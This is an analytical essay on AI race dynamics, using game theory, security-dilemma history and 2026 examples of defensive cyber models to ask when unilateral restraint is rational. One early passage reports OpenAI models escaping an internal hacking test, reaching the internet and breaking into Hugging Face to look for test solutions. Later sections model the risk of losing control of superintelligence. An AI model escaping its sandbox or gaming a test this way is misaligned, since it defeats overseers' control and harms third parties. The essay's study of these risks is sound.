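# Race dynamics in defensive AI deployment: why holding back alone can be irrational even when rivals share values

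## Defensive AI, rivals and the decision to hold back

In an AI race, companies or states build and deploy artificial intelligence faster because others might get ahead of them. They deploy some systems mainly to protect themselves against rivals or attackers, which gives their rivals a reason to do the same. Moving faster leaves less time for testing, but a company or state that would like to slow down may expect to lose by doing so unless the others slow down too.

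A developer might have a new model that is very good at finding software flaws. If it gives the model to the people who maintain browsers, banking systems and power grids, they can repair those flaws before attackers discover them. But the developer's testers are not sure the model will stay within the limits they have set, and its analysts expect a rival to have a comparable model in about six months. The developer can deploy now or hold the model back while testing continues. A defence ministry with an automated system for shooting down drones is in much the same position if its engineers cannot yet say how often the system would mistake a civilian aircraft for a target.

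Each part of the software case had a counterpart in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and OpenAI offers the model only to security customers it has approved. The doubts about safety also had a concrete basis. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test of hacking skill by exploiting an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models had inferred that the platform might hold solutions to the test, according to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. As for the rival, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best closed models with the best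 open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If a developer spends half a year testing a defensive tool, attackers may therefore be able to download a similar one at about the time defenders receive it.

### What counts as defensive

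In software, defence means finding and repairing flaws before attackers exploit them. Defenders benefit from a head start because repairs take time to write and longer to install. They also need a model that could carry out the attacks itself. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is the same underlying model as its general product Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic supplies it only to organisations it has vetted.

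Air defence is the more traditional case. Software picks out an incoming missile or drone from sensor data, predicts its path and assigns an interceptor, often seconds or minutes before impact. A ministry that withholds a better system during testing accepts a known gap in its defences, and has to explain that gap if an attack comes.

In the third and much looser use of the word, an actor protects itself by staying ahead, so that it is never at a rival's mercy. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, argued that the United States leads China by only six to nine months and that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. By this reasoning, almost any advance in AI is defensive, even one with no protective function of its own. A rival can hardly tell such a defence from a bid for dominance. That difficulty is the root of what international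 relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which steps that make one side safer make the other less safe.

### Who decides

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, decide what to train, when to release it and to whom. The leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI and Meta also competing. They answer to investors as well as to their own safety staff. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after their chief executives called for slower progress.

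States write the rules and control exports of advanced chips, but they also compete themselves. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Militaries buy or commission systems for specific threats, usually in secret, so their rivals have to guess what they have deployed.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China follow close behind the American leaders and publish the weights of many of their best models. Once others have copied a model, nobody can recall it or control who uses it. A leading company that withholds its own system from dangerous customers therefore keeps that capability from them only until an open model of similar ability appears.

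Researchers call a situation multipolar when several actors can build or deploy powerful AI and none can command the others. In such a situation, an actor exercises unilateral restraint if it slows down or withholds a system without assurance that its rivals will do the same.

### Four outcomes

When two actors can each race or hold back, there are four possible outcomes. Game theorists label the payoffs R (reward) for mutual restraint, T (temptation) for racing alone, S (the "sucker's payoff") for holding back alone, and P (punishment) for both racing.

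| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **One's own side holds back** | R: both hold back | S: hold back alone |
| **One's own side races** | T: race alone | P: both race |

The letters describe results from one side's point of view, so one actor's T is the other's S. For the developer in the example, R means that both companies finish their tests and no unproven system is in use. T means that the developer has deployed an untested model, which protects its own customers but not the rival's. S means that the rival has deployed an untested model and the developer's customers are exposed for some months. P means that both companies have deployed in a hurry, so both systems pose a safety risk.

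A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, when the front rows of a football crowd stand up, everyone behind them stands too, and soon nobody sees better than before and everyone's legs ache. They would all prefer that everyone sat, but they stay standing because anyone who sits down alone sees only the backs of the people in front.

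The same reasoning applies to the developers. Suppose each rates R at 8, P at 4 and S at 2. If both are racing, a developer that stops alone goes from 4 to 2, so neither stops, even though stopping together would take both from 4 to 8. Mutual racing is an equilibrium whenever each side prefers P to S, whatever the value of T. Whether mutual restraint would also hold, once reached, depends on how T compares with R, and that comparison distinguishes the types of game.

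Unilateral restraint is "individually irrational" when an actor, given what it expects its rivals to do, would serve its own aims better by racing. Those aims need not be selfish. A company might care only about preventing a catastrophe and still conclude that holding back would leave the lead to someone more careless. The term is also not a moral judgement, since people can admire or condemn an act whether or not it benefits the person who does it. The claim depends on the actor's expectations. If the actor is wrong about a rival's progress, or about what the rival would do after seeing it stop, holding back may serve its aims better than racing.

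Martin thinks the leading American companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Within a day of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for slower progress at the frontier, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, Martin writes, wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. He is inferring motives from the outside, and the companies have commercial reasons to present their speed as forced on them. His view does fit a statement signed by more than 1,200 of their employees, "Pacing the Frontier", which says that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist.

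The table simplifies the real contest. Actors can hold back by degrees, and they choose again every few months. There are also more than two of them, so even one company or state that keeps racing may lead the rest to stop holding back.

### How close the contest is

How bad it is to hold back alone depends a good deal on how closely matched the rivals are. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Scholars in this field tend to avoid the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a particular weapon, and many use "technology race" instead. In one of the reviewed studies, Stafford and colleagues modelled such a race and found particular dangers where competitors are closely matched.

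The American companies are closely matched. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). On FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks, Gemini came first with 53.9% and Fable second with 51.4%, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported. These scores come from the vendors themselves. OpenAI released a newer Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 appeared, so a lead between these companies may last only a few weeks. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from her organisation, and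 none met its standard for an employee.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

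Other publications suggest a near tie. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. But a percentage difference in scores and a delay in months are different measures, and both can be right. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also released in December 2025, about 144.6, a difference of 7.4 points, or 5% of the higher score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that difference amounts to a little more than six months of progress. A minister could view the same delay very differently depending on whether it is reported as 3% or seven months.

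The gap may since have widened. In late November 2026, the best public American model scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. It attributes this to tighter American rules on renting chips and to new defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Part of the 18-point difference comes from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method, which somewhat lowered the Chinese models' standing.

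These figures matter for outcome S. If the leader is seven months ahead and holds back for six while the follower keeps up its pace, one month of the lead remains. If the leader holds back for eight, the follower moves ahead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei reasons the same way. He argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, or projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

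This arithmetic is weakest in assuming that the follower keeps up its pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies recover about half of that by learning from American models. If American companies kept new models from the public for six extra months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the ranking might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the American lead more, though probably not eliminate it. By the article's own account, there is little evidence for its estimate of how much Chinese companies gain from American models. The comparison also covers only which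 country's companies are ahead. A delay in defensive deployment does harm even if the United States keeps its lead, because a bank's software, for example, could go unrepaired for six months.

When people in Washington told Qian that a longer lead would make them more comfortable with a slowdown, she asked how long it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks much of the worry is psychological, fed by advantages that matter less than they seem to. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. If she is right, no measured lead will make S look tolerable, and the leading actor will behave much like one that is about to lose.

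The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" all want to avoid systems that nobody understands or controls, but they disagree on the remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google signed it while calling deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. Whether actors who want the same things can stop depends on exactly what they agree about. Two governments, for example, may both want safety and survival while each still wants to be the one that wins.

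## What agreement on values does and does not settle

A government that values survival puts its own country's survival first. If country A ends up safe and country B ends up at A's mercy, A's government will see a success and B's government a disaster. The two governments still have shared values, because they agree on what makes an outcome good or bad, but they lack shared stakes, a stronger condition under which each actor cares equally about every actor's outcome and does not mind who wins.

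Companies can be in the same position. Two developers may both want hospitals to be safe from hackers, but if each cares mainly about the hospitals it serves, each will worry less about a flaw that affects only the other's customers.

Stakes may differ even when neither side is selfish. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish two arguments for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The first is that a nation should race because winning serves its own interests. The second is moral, and also assumes that this nation's victory would be much better for the world. An official who accepts the moral argument may care about the people of both countries equally and still want to win, because she expects the rival to use its power badly. Amodei's argument that democracies must keep their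 lead is of this kind. An official in the rival country could reason the same way about the first country, and both would then race out of concern for everyone.

### Aims that defeat themselves

People with different stakes can defeat their own aims by pursuing them well. In the best-known treatment of this problem, *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes any theory about how to act, whether self-interest or a moral code, as giving each person certain aims. He calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if, when everyone successfully follows it, their aims are certain to be worse achieved than if nobody had (definition quoted in Adams 1989).

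Self-interest is self-defeating when two actors race and both would have done better by stopping. Unselfish aims can also be self-defeating if they differ from person to person. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, applied this point to parents' duties to their children. Suppose two parents can each protect either their own child from a small harm or the other's child from a larger one. If both put their own child first, as we normally expect parents to do, both children suffer the larger harm. A defence minister who owes protection to her own citizens is in a similar position.

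Aims that everyone shares cannot fail in this direct way. Suppose that all actors want only the best outcome for everyone, counted equally. Once they have reached the best possible outcome, none of them can improve it by acting differently, so all of them have followed their aim successfully. Success is therefore never certain to leave them with a worse outcome. Parfit went further and argued that any plausible moral theory must never be directly collectively self-defeating. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, rejects that condition. This dispute does not affect races between states, because governments put their own citizens first whether or not the best moral theory would allow it.

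Parfit's result is easy to overstate, because two people with exactly the same aim can still do badly. Donald Regan, an American philosopher and legal scholar, gave an example in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two people produce 10 units of good if both cooperate, 6 if neither does, and none if only one does. Both count these units in the same way, so they have the same stakes as well as the same values.

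Suppose neither cooperates. If one of them switches alone, the total falls from 6 to 0, so each is already making the best choice given what the other does. They stay at 6 although both would prefer 10. This doesn't contradict Parfit. Both fail to follow the aim successfully only when just one cooperates, because either could then have raised the total by choosing differently. The total in that case is 0, which is worse than 6.

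Something similar could happen with defensive AI. Two developers might agree to hold back their flaw-finding models until the maintainers of a widely used program have repaired it. If both wait, the flaws are repaired before either model is released. If only one waits, the other's release may expose the flaws anyway, and the delay only keeps a useful tool from defenders. Even developers who cared about exactly the same users would therefore each need to know what the other will do. In Regan's example, cooperating is the better choice once each person thinks the other is at least 37.5% likely to cooperate. They could settle the question by talking, since neither gains by misleading the other, but rivals with separate stakes have less reason to believe each other.

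### Two matrices

We can use payoffs to work out how much trust is needed for restraint. The first matrix is a prisoner's dilemma. In the letters introduced earlier, T is 10, R is 7, P is 3 and S is 0 for both rivals.

| Prisoner's dilemma | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 7 | 0 |
| **Race** | 10 | 3 |

If the rival holds back, an actor gets 10 points by racing and 7 by holding back. If the rival races, the actor gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both sides therefore race and get 3 each, although each would get 7 if both held back. A promise from the rival makes no difference, because an actor that believes the promise still gains 3 points by breaking its own.

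Shared stakes would change this. If each side counted the other's payoff as heavily as its own, it would judge each outcome by the total: 14 for mutual restraint, 10 when one side races alone and 6 for mutual racing. Holding back would then be better both against a rival that holds back (14 against 10) and against one that races (10 against 6). With these payoffs, holding back would be better even if each side gave the other's payoff only a little more than 43% of the weight it gave its own.

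The second matrix is an assurance game, in which restraint is best if the rival restrains and racing is best if the rival races. Here R is 10, T is 7, P is 3 and S is −9.

| Assurance game | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | −9 |
| **Race** | 7 | 3 |

Racing alone now pays less than mutual restraint, perhaps because an untested system endangers its owner as well. Both outcomes in which the two sides do the same thing are Nash equilibria. An actor has to decide which of them to expect. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, holding back pays 10q − 9(1 − q) and racing pays 7q + 3(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 0.8. In general, restraint pays if q is at least

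(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

An actor that thinks its rival is 70% likely to hold back should therefore still race, since racing yields 5.8 on average and holding back yields 4.3. Both sides may prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and each may think the other will probably hold back, yet they will still race. The threshold is high mostly because of the heavy loss from holding back alone (S). If that were a loss of 1 instead of 9, the threshold would drop from 80% to 57%.

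Shared stakes help here too, but they do not guarantee restraint. With totals of 20 for mutual restraint, −2 when one side races alone and 6 for mutual racing, the threshold falls to about 27%. Below it, two completely impartial actors would still race, for the same reason that Regan's pair stay at 6.

### Whether racing alone pays

Scholars disagree about which of these matrices describes AI. Most of their models deal with AGI or superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task). Much of the disagreement is about whether T is larger than R, meaning whether an actor gains by racing while its rival holds back.

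*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, gives a simple model in which two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI and receive a benefit A, while the other receives a smaller benefit B. At equal speeds each has an even chance of coming first, but a country that keeps to the baseline against a faster rival has a lower chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, they are in what the paper calls a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game.

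Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 12. With a cost of 10 the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and with a cost of 15 an assurance game. In this model, the threshold is the gain divided by the cost, so a country must be 80% confident of its rival's restraint at a cost of 15, but only 20% confident at a cost of 60. Governments that agree on every value could therefore be in either game, depending on how large they think the danger of speed is relative to the prize.

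Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence must be very dangerous. They start from two assumptions that advocates of racing already accept, that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Such an advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Rivals might not attack if they failed to understand what was at stake, but then the racing state would have no reason to race. They might also hold back if they did not know about the project, but a project of that scale is hard to hide. Or they might expect to win themselves, which implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

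A state that got past this danger could still lose control of its own system, and a system able to overpower every army could also overpower the state that built it. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and a sudden leap leaves the least time to develop controls. Even a well-controlled system would give a handful of people the same advantage over their own parliament and courts. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a rational state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it trusted its rival not to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

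How much trust it would take is less clear, because their two examples give very different thresholds. Their payoff table gives 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone, provided the second number in each cell belongs to the player choosing the row. (Read the other way, restraint would be best whatever the rival did, and trust would not matter.) With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In their other example, the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will go ahead if it stops. It builds, and would stop only if it were at least 90% sure of Chinese restraint. The threshold is so high because the example treats Chinese dominance as being as bad as human extinction, as a state concerned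 only with its own survival would.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, assumes that nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence, and that a side building it alone either wins or causes a disaster that destroys both sides. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint if the probability of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + k), where k is how many times as bad disaster is as winning is good. This threshold is 50% if the two are equally large and 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Amodei and Elon Musk have both given estimates of at least 10%. A commenter objected that leaders may value victory far more than this suggests, for instance if they expect it to save them from ageing and death.

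The post also points out that the fear of losing to a rival never turns this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because the comparison between T and R doesn't involve losing to the rival. The fear still matters, though, because it makes holding back alone look worse. Suppose disaster has a probability of 20% and is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, each side needs to be at least 44% confident that the other will hold back before it is rational to do the same. If losing is five times as bad, each side needs to be at least 71% confident. Speeches about how terrible a rival's victory would be therefore make restraint harder, even though the game is still an assurance game.

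Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a prisoner's dilemma from a different starting point. In their model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how strongly it feels the rivalry. Safety work slows capability growth. A country that pauses to make its systems safer loses security, so both countries cut safety to the minimum.

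The rivalry term, ψ, matters less here than it seems to. If racing adds 10 points to a country's capability, the country gains 10 points of security whatever its rival does and whatever the value of ψ. When both race, each gains 10 and loses 10ψ. If ψ is 0.5, both come out ahead, so on this measure they prefer racing to mutual restraint and there is no dilemma. Both end up worse off only if ψ is above 1, meaning that each country minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. The conclusion depends instead on leaving the risk of disaster out of what countries care about. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a prospective one. That may well describe how some governments think. A government that did count the later danger would have to weigh it against the gain from racing, as in the RAND model.

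### Holding back while the rival races

Fear of disaster may not stop a race that has already begun. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in which countries race for AGI even though they expect a net loss, because they would lose even more by following than by leading. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they do not change the payoffs. That is right in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game a pause can succeed without changing any payoff if it changes what each side expects the other to do. Once each side in the second matrix is confident that the other will hold back, neither wants to give up a payoff of 10 for one of 7.

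Katzke and Futerman also accept that a state should race if its rival does. The same follows from the RAND model, in which both countries suffer the full harm even if only one accelerates. A country that holds back alone is no safer and only reduces its chance of coming first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model of a moratorium on superintelligence, each of two states chooses either to race, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or to pause, in which case it can still win and its victory is safe. The outcome depends on how far one state is ahead, how much better it is to win than to lose (W, from 0 to 1), how uncertain the technology is (σ), and how bad it would be to lose control (C, measured against the value of a safe victory). As C rises, racing is at first the only stable choice, then the states face an assurance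 game, and finally pausing is best whatever the rival does. The table, calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix, shows where these changes occur for equally matched states.

| Two equally matched states | Only racing is stable if C is below | Pausing is always best if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
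| Smaller advantage for the winner (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a state is in an assurance game if it thinks losing control would be five times as bad as a safe victory would be good. At ten times as bad, it should pause even if its rival races. This last result, the most surprising, depends on a fairly small effect. A state that pauses against an equally matched racing rival still has an 18% chance of winning, which reduces the risk of disaster from 15% to about 12%. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, as a real ban on development would, the state would have no such reason to hold back alone.

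A clear lead makes restraint easier in some respects. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with the other values as in the first row. Mutual restraint is then the only stable outcome when C exceeds about 3.6, compared with 8.9 for equally matched states. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, however, the leader pauses while the follower races in the hope of overtaking it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Holding back alone is rational for the leader in this range, but the follower's dangerous project continues.

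Roussel and colleagues believe that states may be moving towards a moratorium because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence is largely opinion polls, experts' statements and new safety institutes, which show public concern more clearly than how governments weigh disaster against victory. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump rescinded in 2025. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

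In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the assumption in all these models that a country becomes more secure against its rivals by cutting safeguards to gain speed. He rejects three beliefs behind it: that a technological lead will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards improves national security overall. In his account, AI capabilities spread so fast that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that clear rules can attract investment, as he thinks environmental standards helped to create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. He also argues that without safeguards, hostile groups can more easily get tools for disinformation and biological weapons. If he is right, a country does better by keeping its safeguards even when its rival drops them, so neither of the games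 above describes the two countries' situation. He attributes the race instead to the interests of companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

His argument works better against abandoning regulation than against fast deployment. A lead of a few months may be useless to a government that seeks lasting dominance, but it gives a bank the time it needs to repair its software. His percentages, like those quoted earlier, also give little indication of the delay in months. The comparison with the car industry does not show how much six months of extra testing would hurt a developer whose rivals release new models every few weeks.

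### From superintelligence to defensive tools

Katzke and Futerman's case for an assurance game depends on the technology being able to destroy whoever builds it. An air-defence system that sometimes mistakes a civilian aircraft for a missile is dangerous, but it won't destroy the state that deploys it, and much of the harm may fall on other people. For an actor deploying ordinary defensive systems, c is therefore probably small, and racing alone is more likely to be worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They propose a treaty only for superintelligence, with separate agreements for technologies such as military drones and automated cyberattacks.

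Defensive deployment has one advantage over the race to superintelligence: the actors choose repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues also studied a version of their model in which countries choose a pace in every round until one builds AGI. Each can hold back until the other accelerates, then accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and mutual restraint brings better returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration, this threat can keep both at the slower pace even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The threat works only if each can see what the other is doing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that dangers which accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could also create conditions for cooperation.

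Holding back alone can be irrational even for actors who share values, because each may still care more about its own safety or believe that only its own victory would be good for the world. It can also be irrational for actors with shared stakes if they expect their rivals to race. But if joint restraint is the best outcome for everyone together, actors with shared stakes, accurate beliefs and assurance that the others will hold back have no reason to race, because doing so would make things worse by their own standards.

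## How a defensive AI system becomes a threat to others

Two governments may each want only to keep what they have, and still frighten each other by the way they protect it. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) gave this problem its name. Herz argued that where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, they keep gathering power.

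In private life, people can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy threatened Britain, but argues that the British navy already held German trade and colonies hostage, whether Britain intended it or not.

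When one country takes a measure to protect itself, its rival can see the measure but not the purpose behind it. A promise of peaceful intent proves little, because a later government may have other aims. The rival therefore assumes the worst and arms itself, which removes some or all of the safety the measure provided. The first country may also take this response as proof that the rival was hostile all along. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) credits Jervis with explaining how states can end up in competition, and even at war, when their goals are fundamentally compatible.

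A British army memorandum from 1903 is an example of this reasoning. Its author was considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one (T), it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did (S), Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did (P), they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The author recommended building, but as Jervis points out, he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build (R).

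### When defence alarms others

The severity of the problem depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy attacking is compared with defending at a given state of technology. To assess this balance, Jervis asks how much a country must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack, and whether the side that strikes first has an advantage.

Whether an arms race dies down depends on how much it costs to counter a rival's new forces. Suppose countries A and B can each cancel a dollar of the other's spending with 50 cents. If A spends $100 million on new forces, B spends $50 million to cancel them. If B's new forces could also be used to attack, A spends $25 million in reply, then B spends $12.5 million, and the total never passes $200 million. If it takes $1.50 to cancel a dollar, the successive sums are $100 million, $150 million, $225 million and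 $338 million, and they keep growing until one country runs out of money.

In a crisis, a government that fears war has a reason to use its weapons at once if they are easy to destroy before they leave their bases. Its rival knows this and has the same reason. If the weapons on both sides would survive an attack, both governments can wait.

The severity also depends on whether a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Jervis combined this factor with the offence-defence balance to describe four possible worlds.

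| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | The security dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often all be fairly secure |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations give some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming each other |

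Europe in 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, largely because its leaders believed that attackers had a great advantage. Each side hurried to mobilise first, even though trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defence. Jervis argues that if the generals had understood this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. He thinks most periods of history belong in the top right of the table, where attack is harder than defence but the two are difficult to tell apart.

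A state's vulnerability also matters. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because the sea gave it time to respond. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor showed its intentions, so it interfered in its neighbours' politics early. Jervis concludes that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of guessing. He adds that losing to a rival does less harm if the two countries have compatible ideologies or a common culture. Shared values can therefore ease the dilemma by making S, the payoff for cooperating when the rival defects, less terrible.

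### Missile defence

A missile shield can be very threatening between nuclear powers, even though it does nothing until someone else attacks. Nuclear powers deter each other because neither can stop the other's missiles, and each would still have enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate. A side that could block the retaliation would no longer have this reason not to attack.

Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by A would destroy 90% of B's. B could still fire 100 in reply, which is enough to deter A. Now suppose A builds a shield that stops 90% of incoming warheads. If B attacked first with all 1,000, 100 would get through and A would still suffer a catastrophe, but if A attacked first, only 10 of B's surviving warheads would get through. The shield protects A far better when A attacks first, so B has reason to worry even if A built it only out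 of fear.

B can restore its deterrent by expanding its arsenal to 10,000 warheads. If A's surprise attack still destroyed 90% of them, 1,000 would survive and 100 would get through the shield, as many as could have reached A before it had one. If B attacked first, 1,000 warheads would reach A, also the same number as before the shield. A is as exposed as it was then, but both sides have spent a great deal of money and B has 9,000 more warheads.

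In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to avoid this sort of contest by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side only two small sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. Jervis explains that some arms controllers opposed shields around cities, which let their owner attack without fear of retaliation, but favoured shields around missile fields, which protect the ability to retaliate.

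Jervis cites the treaty and the naval agreements of the 1920s as rare cases in which states agreed to limit weapons useful for attack. He thinks such agreements are rare either because states do not always want their rivals to be secure or because offensive weapons are hard to identify. Missile defences were at least easy to see, since they needed large radars and launch sites that satellites could photograph. Even so, the United States withdrew from the two-party treaty in 2002, arguing that it needed protection against terrorists and smaller hostile states, which were outside the treaty.

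### Finding flaws before a rival does

A navy has to study how to hunt submarines to find out whether its own missile submarines are safe. Jervis noted that this research also helps it hunt the other side's. AI that finds software flaws poses the same problem. The model searches a program's code for places where an unexpected input would make the program misbehave. It may then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, to check that the flaw is real. Defenders and attackers do the same work up to this point, after which the defender writes a patch and the attacker uses the exploit.

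Developers have therefore tried to separate defence from attack by choosing who gets the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the purpose as giving defenders a head start. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks* reports that the permitted work included penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's consent. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

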